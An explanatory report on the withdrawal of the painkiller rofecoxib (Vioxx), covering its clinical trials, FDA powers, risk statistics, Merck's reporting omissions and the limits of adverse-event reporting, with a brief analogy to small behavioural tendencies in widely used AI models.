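# The rofecoxib (Vioxx) withdrawal: how drug regulators weighed a small added risk in millions of users, and what it implies for AI models

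## The drug, its market and the ways risk is stated

Rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, was a prescription painkiller used mainly for arthritis. More than 80 million people worldwide took it between May 1999 and September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo.

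Health Canada (2004), the Canadian regulator, told the public at the time of the withdrawal that a user's individual risk of heart attack or stroke remained small, though it rose with use beyond 18 months. A doctor with a few dozen patients on the drug would hardly have noticed the added risk. Yet one estimate for the United States is 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a figure of about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the country, and compares this with the harm from certain drugs for irregular heartbeat, which likely killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. Senator Charles Grassley, opening a hearing on the case in November 2004, spoke of "one of the worst drug disasters in history" (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005).

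The regulator's reassurance and the senator's alarm can both be right, because total harm depends on how many people use a product and how common the harm already is, as well as on the added risk to each user. How much added risk a regulator should accept is a hard question. A similar question arises when AI models with hundreds of millions of users show a mild tendency, meaning a systematic leaning in behaviour that is slight or rare in any one conversation.

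### Painkillers, the stomach and COX-2

Rofecoxib is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac. NSAIDs relieve pain and inflammation by blocking cyclo-oxygenase (COX), an enzyme that the body uses to make prostaglandins and related chemical messengers. But these messengers have several unrelated functions, and a drug that stops the body from making one may also stop it from making others.

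The enzyme comes in two main forms. COX-2 makes the prostaglandins behind pain and inflammation. Karha and Topol (2004) explain in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that COX-1 works in the stomach lining, where its products protect the tissue, and in platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they relieve pain but also remove some of the stomach's protection. Long use can cause an ulcer or serious, sometimes life-threatening, bleeding.

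A drug that blocked COX-2 but spared COX-1 should relieve pain without harming the stomach. Rofecoxib was one such drug, known as a COX-2 inhibitor, and its main American competitors were celecoxib (Celebrex) and, later, valdecoxib (Bextra). Jenkins and Seligman (2005), two senior officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that the primary goal in developing these drugs was to reduce serious stomach and bowel bleeding.

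The same selectivity may explain the harm to the heart. In platelets, COX-1 helps produce thromboxane A2, which makes platelets clump and blood vessels narrow. COX-2 helps produce prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. A drug that blocks only COX-2 leaves thromboxane with less to oppose it, which shifts the balance towards clotting. The cardiologists Karha and Topol say this mechanism could in theory affect every COX-2 inhibitor.

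Jenkins and Seligman were less persuaded. Several large trials had found no clear difference in heart risk between COX-2 inhibitors and ibuprofen or diclofenac. Low-dose aspirin blocks COX-1, so it should have restored the balance, but in several studies it had not removed the excess risk. They also pointed out that selectivity is a matter of degree, and that the "selective" drugs overlap considerably with the older ones. Rofecoxib was still found to raise the risk, but these points bear on whether it was a special case or only the drug in a large family for which researchers had the best data.

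### Approval and sales

The FDA approved rofecoxib on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Karha and Topol report that the supporting trials had lasted three to six months and had enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease. Little was therefore known about the drug's effects on people who would take it for years or who already had heart disease.

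American doctors could prescribe rofecoxib to patients unlike those in the trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007), a licensed doctor may generally prescribe an approved drug for longer, at a different dose or to a different sort of patient than the label describes. Doctors did so with rofecoxib. American pharmacies dispensed an estimated 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions between 1999 and September 2004, and 17.6 per cent were for more than 25 mg a day. The label did not recommend 50 mg a day for chronic use.

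Advertising helped rofecoxib reach millions of users. Worldwide sales in 2003 came to $2.5 billion. Grassley told the Senate Finance Committee that Merck had spent $160 million on advertising directly to consumers, that 20 million people had reportedly taken the drug, and that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, had paid more than $1 billion for it. In *Author's Reply*, a letter to *PLoS Medicine*, Kravitz (2006) wrote that hundreds of thousands of patients had sought and received prescriptions after watching television advertisements. He objected that mass marketing came before anyone had good information on the balance of risk and benefit, though he did not accuse Merck of impropriety. He argued that a two-year moratorium on consumer advertising for new drugs would have left time to gather that information.

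Most of the 80 million people who had taken rofecoxib had stopped by the time it was withdrawn. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports about two million users worldwide at that time, while *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals* gives the same number for the United States alone. Karha and Topol still called the withdrawal the largest of any prescription drug in history.

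These are the main dates, up to the FDA's review of the whole class in 2005:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib. |
| March 2000 | Merck completes VIGOR, a trial in which patients on rofecoxib have more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. |
| February 2001 | An FDA advisory committee discusses VIGOR, and the FDA and Merck begin to negotiate a new label. |
| 11 April 2002 | The label changes to include information on heart risk. |
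| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws the drug worldwide because of APPROVe, a trial against placebo. |
| 16–18 February 2005 | Two FDA advisory committees meet jointly to review the COX-2 inhibitors and other NSAIDs. |
| 6 April 2005 | Jenkins and Seligman recommend a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, for all prescription NSAIDs, and the withdrawal of Bextra. |

### What the FDA could order before 2007

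Fourteen months passed between the committee's discussion of VIGOR and the new label, partly because the law gave the FDA less leverage over a company once its drug was approved. Until then, the company could not sell the drug unless the agency judged that its known benefits outweighed its known risks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the FDA's powers in *Drug Safety* (2006). The FDA could require companies to report suspected side effects, within 15 days if they were serious and not on the label. It could also withdraw a drug's approval after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If a drug posed an "imminent hazard", the Secretary of Health and Human Services could suspend approval before any hearing, a power the government had used once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. Companies voluntarily made all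 ten safety withdrawals between 2000 and the time of GAO's review.

The FDA could collect reports about a drug and end its sales, but it had no explicit authority to order other safety measures, so it asked for them and bargained. Regulations required a company to update its label once there was reasonable evidence of a serious hazard, but the wording was negotiable. KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reports that Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in March 2005 that once a drug was on sale, the agency could not dictate its label and had to negotiate the specific language with the company. Merck had rejected several of the FDA's proposals for the rofecoxib label, and the FDA had rejected many of Merck's. CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power* reports that Kweder regarded the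 delay in getting the information onto the label as the lapse in the case.

The FDA's power to require new research was even narrower. According to GAO, the agency could require a study after approval in only three situations: when it had approved a drug for a serious illness through an accelerated route, when it had relied on animal evidence because human trials were unethical or unfeasible, and when a drug already on sale lacked adequate labelling for children. None of these covered a heart-safety trial in adults taking an ordinary arthritis drug. This complicates Karha and Topol's charge that the FDA failed to require Merck to prove rofecoxib safe after VIGOR, because the agency could have used the threat of withdrawal to press for such a trial but had no power to order one.

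FDA officials disagreed about how much the missing powers mattered. Kweder asked the senators for stronger authority over labels and trials, but *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change*, in Psychiatric News, reports that a second FDA official contradicted that testimony before a Senate committee within days. The Congressional Research Service also recorded a common criticism that the agency was not fully using the authority it had. That criticism has some merit, since a company that refuses a warning risks losing the whole product. But threatening withdrawal is a clumsy way to get a paragraph added to the label of a drug that the regulator still thinks does more good than harm. The threat worked better when the FDA wanted a drug off the market. Jenkins and Seligman recommended that the agency ask Pfizer to withdraw Bextra voluntarily and start formal proceedings if Pfizer refused,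 and Bextra left the market that month. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and safety studies.

### How to state a risk

Arguments about rofecoxib depend on a few measures that are easy to confuse. If researchers follow 1,000 people for one year, the group contributes 1,000 person-years, as would 500 people followed for two years. If nobody in the group of 1,000 takes the drug and eight have a heart attack, the background rate is 8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years.

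Now suppose that among comparable people who do take the drug the rate is 10.4 per 1,000 person-years. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the relative risk, 1.3. Subtracting the first from the second gives the excess risk, 2.4 cases per 1,000 person-years. The two are linked:

excess risk = background rate × (relative risk − 1)

or, here, 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

A doctor with 50 such patients would expect 0.4 heart attacks a year among them without the drug and 0.52 with it. That is about one additional heart attack every eight years, and the doctor could not tell from the patient which one it was. Over a million person-years, the same excess is 2,400 heart attacks.

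The background rate matters as much as the relative risk. If an event is a hundred times rarer, the same relative risk adds a hundredth as many cases. Even a tenfold increase in a rare event can add fewer cases than a 30 per cent increase in a common one:

| Background rate per 1,000 person-years | Relative risk | Extra cases per 1,000 person-years | Extra cases per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
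| 8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2,400 |
| 0.08 | 1.3 | 0.024 | 24 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 0.72 | 720 |

Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a modest relative risk was enough to do a great deal of damage.

The figure of 80 million users can also mislead because it doesn't show how long each person took the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues say that the excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial could translate into 1.3 million extra events worldwide, which is 80 million multiplied by 0.016. But patients in APPROVe took rofecoxib for up to three years, and this calculation applies their excess risk to everyone who ever received a prescription. Someone who took the drug for a month after an operation contributed only a twelfth of a person-year. The true number of extra events was almost certainly well below 1.3 million.

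Every such estimate also carries statistical uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In British medical records from the whole period of sale, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that current users of rofecoxib had 1.18 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure that past users had, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.29. At a background rate of 8 cases per 1,000 person-years, that is an excess of 1.4 cases, and anything from 0.6 to 2.3 would fit the data. The records from the first year alone gave a ratio of 0.51, or about half the risk, but the interval ran from 0.06 to 4.33, which is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a fourfold risk. Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for differences between users and non-users that the researchers failed to measure.

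Published studies use several near-equivalents of relative risk. A hazard ratio compares the rates of an event per unit of time. Jenkins and Seligman note that people often use "hazard ratio" and "relative risk" interchangeably, although a single hazard ratio describes the risk well only if the ratio stays constant over time. An odds ratio comes from studies that start with people who have had the event and look back at what they took. For an event as uncommon in any given year as a heart attack, it is close to the relative risk.

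Any risk ratio, whatever it is called, depends on the comparison group. If patients on one painkiller have twice as many heart attacks as patients on another, the first drug may have doubled the risk, the second may have halved it, or both effects may have contributed. Only a comparison with patients taking neither drug can show which explanation is right, and VIGOR, the trial that first raised concern about rofecoxib, had no such group.

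## What the clinical trials showed about heart attacks

Merck designed the VIGOR trial to test whether rofecoxib did less damage to the stomach than an older NSAID. Doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000, *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*). They randomly assigned 4,047 patients to take 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and 4,029 to take 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The median follow-up was nine months.

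VIGOR tested rofecoxib at twice the highest dose that the FDA had approved for long-term use. Jenkins and Seligman explain that this dose served as a "worst case" for bleeding, because if it spared the stomach, the ordinary dose should too. The trial excluded anyone taking aspirin, which blocks COX-1 and would have made the comparison less clear. About 4 per cent of the patients therefore went without preventive aspirin, even though they had a history of heart disease or stroke that would normally call for it.

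Rofecoxib and naproxen relieved arthritis about equally well, and rofecoxib was clearly easier on the stomach, but more patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen. The table combines the results from Bombardier and colleagues with later counts from Merck's 2005 briefing for the FDA's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, and from the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. "Clotting events" are heart attacks, strokes and other serious events caused by clots. Specialists who did not know which drug the patient had taken confirmed each event.

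| Event in VIGOR | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeds and other confirmed stomach events | 56 | 121 | 0.46 (0.33–0.64) |
| Of these, complicated events such as perforation or major bleeding | 16 | 37 | 0.43 (0.24–0.78) |
| Heart attacks, as published in 2000 | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.4–17.4) |
| Heart attacks, with three missing from the publication | 20 | 4 | 5.0 (1.7–20.1) |
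| All confirmed clotting events | 45 | 19 | 2.38 (1.39–4.00) |

Patients had 21 stomach events per 1,000 person-years on rofecoxib and 45 on naproxen, so treating about 42 patients with rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year spared one of them a stomach event. The balance changes when only the more serious harms are counted, because the rofecoxib group had 21 fewer complicated stomach events than the naproxen group but 26 more clotting events. In both groups, 0.2 per cent of patients died from cardiovascular causes.

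Bombardier and colleagues reported the heart attack result as a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen compared with rofecoxib, rather than as a higher risk for rofecoxib, which made it read as a benefit of naproxen. They also noted that the few patients who should have been on aspirin accounted for 38 per cent of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant. A doctor could conclude that rofecoxib was safe for ordinary patients, as long as those with heart disease also took aspirin.

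### Harm from rofecoxib or protection from naproxen

The rate of clotting events in VIGOR was 16.0 per 1,000 person-years on rofecoxib and 6.8 on naproxen. Nobody knows what it would have been in the same patients on neither drug. If it would have been 6.8, naproxen had no effect and rofecoxib caused the whole difference of 9.2 events per 1,000 person-years. If it would have been 16.0, rofecoxib was harmless and naproxen prevented those 9.2 events. A rate in between would mean that rofecoxib caused some of the difference and naproxen's protection explained the rest, and a rate below 6.8 would mean that both drugs did harm. The review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* calls the result inconclusive because the trial had no placebo group.

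Merck argued that naproxen protected against heart attacks, and it had some evidence. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping platelets from clumping, and it works only if it blocks nearly all of their thromboxane all the time. In a laboratory comparison that Merck ran with outside researchers, naproxen at the VIGOR dose kept thromboxane blocked to this degree from one tablet to the next. Ibuprofen reached that level only at its peak, diclofenac stayed well below it, and rofecoxib had no more effect than a placebo. Naproxen lengthened bleeding time by about 79 per cent, within the range for aspirin. In VIGOR, patients on naproxen also had two to three and a half times as many side effects of weakened clotting, such as bruises and nosebleeds, as patients on rofecoxib. In a trial of 464 patients recovering from a heart attack, flurbiprofen, another NSAID with a strong effect on platelets,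 had cut further heart attacks by 71 per cent compared with placebo.

But Merck acknowledged that nobody had tested whether naproxen prevented heart attacks. To account for the whole result, naproxen would also have had to be very protective, preventing 58 per cent of clotting events and 76 per cent of heart attacks (80 per cent with the three missing cases included).

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and found that it reduced heart attacks by only 14 per cent (relative risk 0.86, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). Studies funded by Merck tended to show more protection than the others. If naproxen multiplies the risk of a clotting event by 0.86, the ratio of 2.38 in VIGOR means that rofecoxib multiplied it by about 2.0 (2.38 × 0.86). Even at 0.75, the most favourable end of the interval, rofecoxib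 multiplied the risk by 1.8. Merck could fairly object that patients in everyday practice take naproxen at lower doses and miss tablets, so these studies may understate the effect of regular dosing. But 14 per cent is still far below the 76 per cent reduction that naproxen would need to produce to explain the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR.

Later trials did not support the explanation that naproxen was protective. TARGET compared another COX-2 inhibitor, lumiracoxib, with naproxen in one half of the trial and with ibuprofen in the other. Merck noted that lumiracoxib looked worse than naproxen (hazard ratio 1.46) but not worse than ibuprofen (0.76), as one would expect if naproxen were protective. Neither difference was statistically significant. Jenkins and Seligman found that the rate of cardiovascular events was almost the same on naproxen (7.6 per 1,000 person-years) as on ibuprofen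 (7.4). The hazard ratios differed because the rate on lumiracoxib was 11 in the naproxen half of the trial and 5.8 in the ibuprofen half, for reasons that remain unclear.

ADAPT, a trial in people aged 70 and over with a family history of Alzheimer's disease, compared naproxen with a placebo. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* (2006) reports that the trial had 2,528 participants and used 220 mg of naproxen sodium twice a day. In the preliminary results that the FDA saw, deaths, heart attacks and strokes were most common on naproxen and least common on placebo. Merck correctly replied that the ADAPT dose was less than half the VIGOR dose, so the trial doesn't rule out the naproxen explanation. But because of these results, Jenkins and Seligman decided that they could not treat naproxen as equal to a placebo, let alone better. If naproxen raises the risk at all, VIGOR, which compared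 the two drugs, understates the harm from rofecoxib.

### The clotting hypothesis

Researchers suspected that rofecoxib might cause clots before VIGOR. Before the drug went on sale, studies had shown that volunteers taking rofecoxib or celecoxib had less of a prostacyclin breakdown product in their urine. Their platelets kept making thromboxane as before, so the researchers suggested that the drugs might promote clotting. Merck included the rofecoxib data in its 1998 application to the FDA. According to the review *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, such findings had raised concerns about the heart before any clinical data were available.

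The trials in that application did not support the idea. Among about 5,400 patients with osteoarthritis, the common form that comes with wear and age, the relative risk of a clotting event on rofecoxib was 0.92 compared with older NSAIDs. But the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the data could not exclude an increase in risk of as much as two thirds.

If the hypothesis is right, the harm should begin soon after a patient starts the drug, just as the benefit of aspirin does. The VIGOR results fit this prediction. Karha and Topol date the separation between the two groups to within 30 days, and Merck dates it to about one month. Older NSAIDs should also be safer than COX-2 inhibitors, because they reduce thromboxane as well, but the evidence for this was poor. In CLASS, a trial with about 8,000 patients, celecoxib caused no more cardiovascular events than ibuprofen or diclofenac.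 In EDGE, with about 7,100 patients, the relative risk for the COX-2 inhibitor etoricoxib compared with diclofenac was 1.07. Jenkins and Seligman based the doubts they expressed in 2005 mainly on these trials, and inferred that at least some of the older drugs must be harmful too.

Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that ibuprofen and diclofenac don't hold thromboxane down all day, as Merck's own laboratory comparison had shown, so for many hours a patient on either drug may be in much the same position as a patient on rofecoxib. In that case, CLASS and EDGE compared drugs with similar effects. It is harder to reconcile the hypothesis with the finding that low-dose aspirin didn't remove the excess risk, although few patients in the rofecoxib trials took aspirin. Almost two decades after VIGOR, *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* still described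 how COX-2 protects the heart as not fully understood.

Jenkins and Seligman doubted the theory of how rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, but they still concluded that the drug raised the risk, mainly because of a trial that compared it with a placebo.

### APPROVe and the first 18 months

That trial was APPROVe, which Merck began in 2000 to test whether rofecoxib could stop colon polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from returning. It enrolled 2,586 patients who had already had polyps removed. For up to three years, 1,287 of them took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest recommended dose for long-term use, and 1,299 took a placebo. Rofecoxib reduced the polyp recurrence rate from 54.8 to 40.9 per cent. But on 17 September 2004 the outside board that monitored patients' safety advised stopping the treatment. Merck learned of this six days later and withdrew the drug within a week.

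The board saw figures showing confirmed clotting events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.96 (confidence interval 1.20 to 3.19). *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* gave final counts of 46 and 26, or 15.0 and 7.8 per 1,000 person-years, an excess of 7.2. Five patients in each group died during treatment or within two weeks of stopping. Because the comparison was with placebo, naproxen could not explain the result, and the dose was one that doctors commonly prescribed.

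Merck pointed out that events accumulated at about the same pace in both groups for the first 18 months and diverged only after that. A statistical test suggested that the relative risk had changed over time (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern about six times in a thousand). The company concluded that there was no evidence of added risk during the first 18 months. If that were right, most people who had ever taken rofecoxib would have escaped harm, because they had stopped sooner.

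However, 70 events are too few to divide in this way. Suppose that 35 of them fell in the first 18 months, and that rofecoxib raised the risk by half from the first day. The expected split would be 21 events against 14, but two equally safe treatments would often produce a split that uneven by chance. With 35 events, researchers would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance, so failing to detect it could not show that the early months were safe.

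The results are also odd for a drug that becomes harmful only after 18 months. According to Merck's briefing, the gap after that point came mostly from a slowdown of events in the placebo group. If rofecoxib had begun to do harm then, one would expect events to become more frequent among the patients taking it. The early separation in VIGOR is also hard to reconcile with 18 months of safe use, although VIGOR used double the dose and compared rofecoxib with naproxen. When Jüni and colleagues grouped the arthritis trials by length, the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.33 in those shorter than six months and 2.17 in the longer ones. The confidence interval for the short trials ran from 0.90 to 6.03, so this is weak evidence of early harm.

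In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a correction to its report of the APPROVe trial. The report had described one version of the test for whether the risk changed over time, but gave the result of another. Under the version described, the change was not statistically significant, so the correction withdrew the statement that the risk became apparent only after 18 months. It did not alter the finding of a doubled risk over the whole trial.

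### The Alzheimer's trials

The best evidence in rofecoxib's favour came from two placebo-controlled trials in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems. Merck hoped the drug would slow or prevent dementia, but it did neither. The trials were still informative about heart attacks and strokes because they were large, some patients stayed in them for up to four years, and both events are common at that age. After VIGOR, Merck checked the interim data and found fewer clotting events on rofecoxib than on placebo (relative risk 0.85, confidence interval 0.53 to 1.35). The final relative risk was 1.01 (0.67 to 1.53). Jenkins and Seligman counted these trials among those that had failed to reproduce the APPROVe result.

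The relative risk was 1.01, but the confidence interval includes an increase of about 50 per cent. The final data also resembled APPROVe in one respect, with fewer events on rofecoxib in the first 18 months and more afterwards. Merck had attributed this pattern to chance in 2003 because it did not appear when the company combined all its trials. The pattern is one of the few pieces of independent evidence for a delayed effect.

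Thirty-six patients on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo died during treatment or within two weeks of stopping it, or 21 and 10 per 1,000 person-years. Clots in the heart, brain or blood vessels caused 11 of the deaths on rofecoxib and 5 of those on placebo. In the larger trial, another 17 patients from the rofecoxib group and 5 from the placebo group died later, after they had stopped treatment. In the smaller trial, another 4 and 2 did. Merck reported these figures to the FDA's advisers in 2005 and accepted that the difference during treatment was statistically significant. But it argued that if the drug were to blame, a particular cause of death would be expected to stand out, and none did. It added that it had follow-up information on fewer than half of the patients who left the larger trial.

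Others saw the deaths as a warning that Merck had been slow to report. In a 2008 *JAMA* paper, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal drew on company documents that had come out in litigation. They reported that an internal Merck analysis from April 2001 had shown higher mortality on rofecoxib in the Alzheimer's trials, and that the company did not disclose it to the FDA in time.

If researchers stop counting deaths two weeks after a patient's last tablet, they miss patients who felt ill, stopped taking the drug and died a month later. Intention-to-treat analysis instead follows everyone to the end of the trial in the group they were randomly assigned to. This keeps the two groups comparable, but it also includes deaths unrelated to the drug.

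The excess of deaths was too large to dismiss, especially since the drug wasn't helping these patients. But with only 16 deaths from clots during treatment, the trials can't show that rofecoxib caused fatal heart problems.

### Adding the trials together

Most trials of rofecoxib were too small and too short to reveal anything about heart attacks. In the arthritis trials that Jüni and colleagues collected, the typical background rate was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. At that rate, a group of 1,000 patients followed for six months would have less than one heart attack on average.

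Researchers can learn more by pooling such trials. They first compare rofecoxib with the control treatment inside each trial, so that like is still compared with like, and then average the results. Trials with more events get more weight. In the simplest method, each trial contributes the logarithm of its relative risk, and its weight is one divided by the square of the standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is:

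pooled log relative risk = sum of (weight × log relative risk) ÷ sum of weights

APPROVe and the Alzheimer's trials seem to contradict each other, with relative risks of 1.96 and 1.01. Their confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.25 and 0.21 on the logarithmic scale, so a pooled estimate gives APPROVe 42 per cent of the weight and the Alzheimer's trials 58 per cent. The pooled relative risk is 1.33, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.82. Together, the results suggest a moderate increase in risk, though the difference between them is at the edge of what chance would explain.

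A cumulative analysis starts with the earliest trial and repeats this calculation as each later trial is added, in the order their results became available. Researchers can then see when the evidence of harm first became strong.

Jüni and colleagues pooled the heart attack data from 18 trials of rofecoxib in patients with arthritis or similar conditions. They dated each trial by when its data first reached the FDA, a conference or a journal. The trials before VIGOR had 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and showed no sign of a difference in risk. VIGOR alone added 24. By the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the relative risk was 2.30, and a year later it was 2.24. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

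That conclusion goes further than their data. So many of the heart attacks came from VIGOR that its use of naproxen as the comparison drug also makes the pooled figure hard to interpret. When Jüni and colleagues separated the trials by comparison group, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other NSAIDs and only 1.04 against placebo. They correctly noted that differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). But there were also too few heart attacks to reveal a real difference between the groups, and the confidence interval for the placebo figure ran from 0.34 to 3.12. Merck's own pooled analysis, from September 2000, covered more than 28,000 patients and kept the three comparisons separate. It found more events with rofecoxib than with naproxen, and no discernible difference between rofecoxib and placebo or other NSAIDs. Jüni and colleagues objected that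 Merck had diluted any effect on heart attacks by combining them with strokes and other events, and had included cases that no independent committee had checked.

An analysis restricted to placebo-controlled trials avoids the naproxen problem altogether. Joseph Ross and colleagues published one in 2009, based on 30 such trials with 20,152 participants, among them APPROVe and the Alzheimer's trials. They counted clotting events and deaths from any cause. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx* reports that the data became available to them through lawsuits against Merck, and that all six authors had done paid work for the plaintiffs. The table sets their results beside those of Jüni and colleagues:

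| Data available by | Analysis | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | Jüni: heart attacks, any comparison group | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) |
| December 2000 | Ross: clotting events or death, placebo only | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
| June 2001 | Ross | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| End of 2001 | Jüni | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) |
| April 2002 | Ross | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| September 2004 | Ross | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

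The December 2000 estimate from Ross and colleagues was alarming but very uncertain. Six months later the estimate had fallen to 1.35, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 1. By April 2002, when the FDA and Merck finally changed the label, the interval excluded 1. The estimate changed little after that, even with the APPROVe trial included.

The June 2001 result was only borderline significant, and it is weaker than it looks because retesting the data with each new trial raises the chance of a false alarm. Counting every death also gives the Alzheimer's trials a large influence, so the result depends partly on whether rofecoxib caused the deaths in those trials. Even so, by the spring of 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal, the placebo-controlled trials pointed to an increase in risk of around 40 per cent. By mid-2001, a regulator with all the data would have had good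 grounds to demand a proper heart-safety trial, though not proof of harm.

### What the published reports left out

The three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR publication all occurred in patients on rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, disclosed the omission in December 2005 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the original article. By then, a Merck memo had emerged in a lawsuit. According to CMAJ, it indicated that at least two of the article's authors had known of the extra cases in July 2000, four and a half months before publication. Merck replied that the heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance and did not materially change the conclusions.

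A fixed cut-off date is normal practice, and the change in relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The extra cases had a greater effect on the aspirin argument. In HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman said that they undid the conclusion that only people already at high risk were in danger. He also said that a Merck editor had deleted data, including numbers of heart attacks and deaths, from a draft two days before it was submitted to the journal.

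The full count of clotting events, 45 against 19, also reached readers late. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that a 2002 analysis used unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports to show a statistically significant increase. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published article on ADVANTAGE, a 12-week trial of rofecoxib against naproxen in more than 5,500 patients with osteoarthritis, also left out some of the deaths. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had run the trial and written the first draft, and that he had relied on the cardiovascular data the company gave him.

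These omissions misled doctors more than they misled the FDA. The agency's files on VIGOR already showed a fivefold difference in heart attacks in 2001, and Jüni and colleagues found it there. But the FDA did not know what Merck's own statisticians had found when they analyzed mortality in the Alzheimer's trials, while it was weighing those trials as the company's main evidence that rofecoxib was no worse than a placebo.

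## Why adverse event reports missed the risk and what health records showed

About 4,000 patients took rofecoxib in the VIGOR trial, while millions of people were taking it outside the trial. To learn how the drug affected those millions, regulators could wait for doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, or search the records that hospitals, pharmacies and insurers already kept. The FDA relied mainly on reports.

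A spontaneous report begins when a doctor notices something unexpected in a patient, suspects that a drug may have caused it, and tells the regulator or the manufacturer. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions go unreported. The Institute of Medicine's *Challenges for the FDA* (2007), a summary of a workshop on drug safety, adds that the FDA has trouble learning from its reports how many people took a drug or how many of them had the event. Without both numbers, it cannot calculate the rate of the event or compare rates to find a relative risk.

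Adverse event reports can still reveal a harm that hardly ever happens without the drug. Drazen (2005), in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, gives the examples of sudden liver failure and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle. Doctors see such cases so rarely that they look for a cause and readily suspect a new drug, so a few reports may be enough to reveal the harm. Severe skin reactions were a main reason Jenkins and Seligman recommended withdrawing Bextra, and the FDA had by then received seven reports of patients on the drug dying from them.

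Heart attacks caused by a drug are much harder to detect from reports. Suppose a drug raises the heart attack rate by 30 per cent, from a background rate of 8 per 1,000 person-years. Over a million person-years, users would have 10,400 heart attacks instead of 8,000. A heart attack in an elderly person with arthritis is not unusual, so each doctor has little reason to suspect the drug. If doctors report 1 per cent of cases, the regulator receives 104 reports instead of 80. But the regulator doesn't know how many reports to expect, and it would also receive 104 if the drug were harmless and doctors reported 1.3 per cent of cases.

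Jenkins and Seligman wrote in 2005 that small increases in common events are "impossible to detect from spontaneous reporting systems". Decades on the market without an alarm therefore did not show, they argued, that ibuprofen and the other older NSAIDs were safe for the heart. Drazen noted that the harms this system tends to miss have the larger effect on public health.

Analysts can partly make up for not knowing how many people took a drug by comparing its reports with all the reports in a database. If heart attacks make up 2 per cent of all reports but 6 per cent of the reports about one drug, they are three times as common as expected for that drug. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, applied a refined version of this method to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international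 collection of reports. They counted a signal when the lower end of the ratio's 90 per cent interval reached 2. Rofecoxib reached that threshold for heart attacks in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn it. By 2006 the figure was 48. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in these reports, 93 per cent had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk had become news. Patadia and colleagues suspect that lawyers encouraged some of the late reports.

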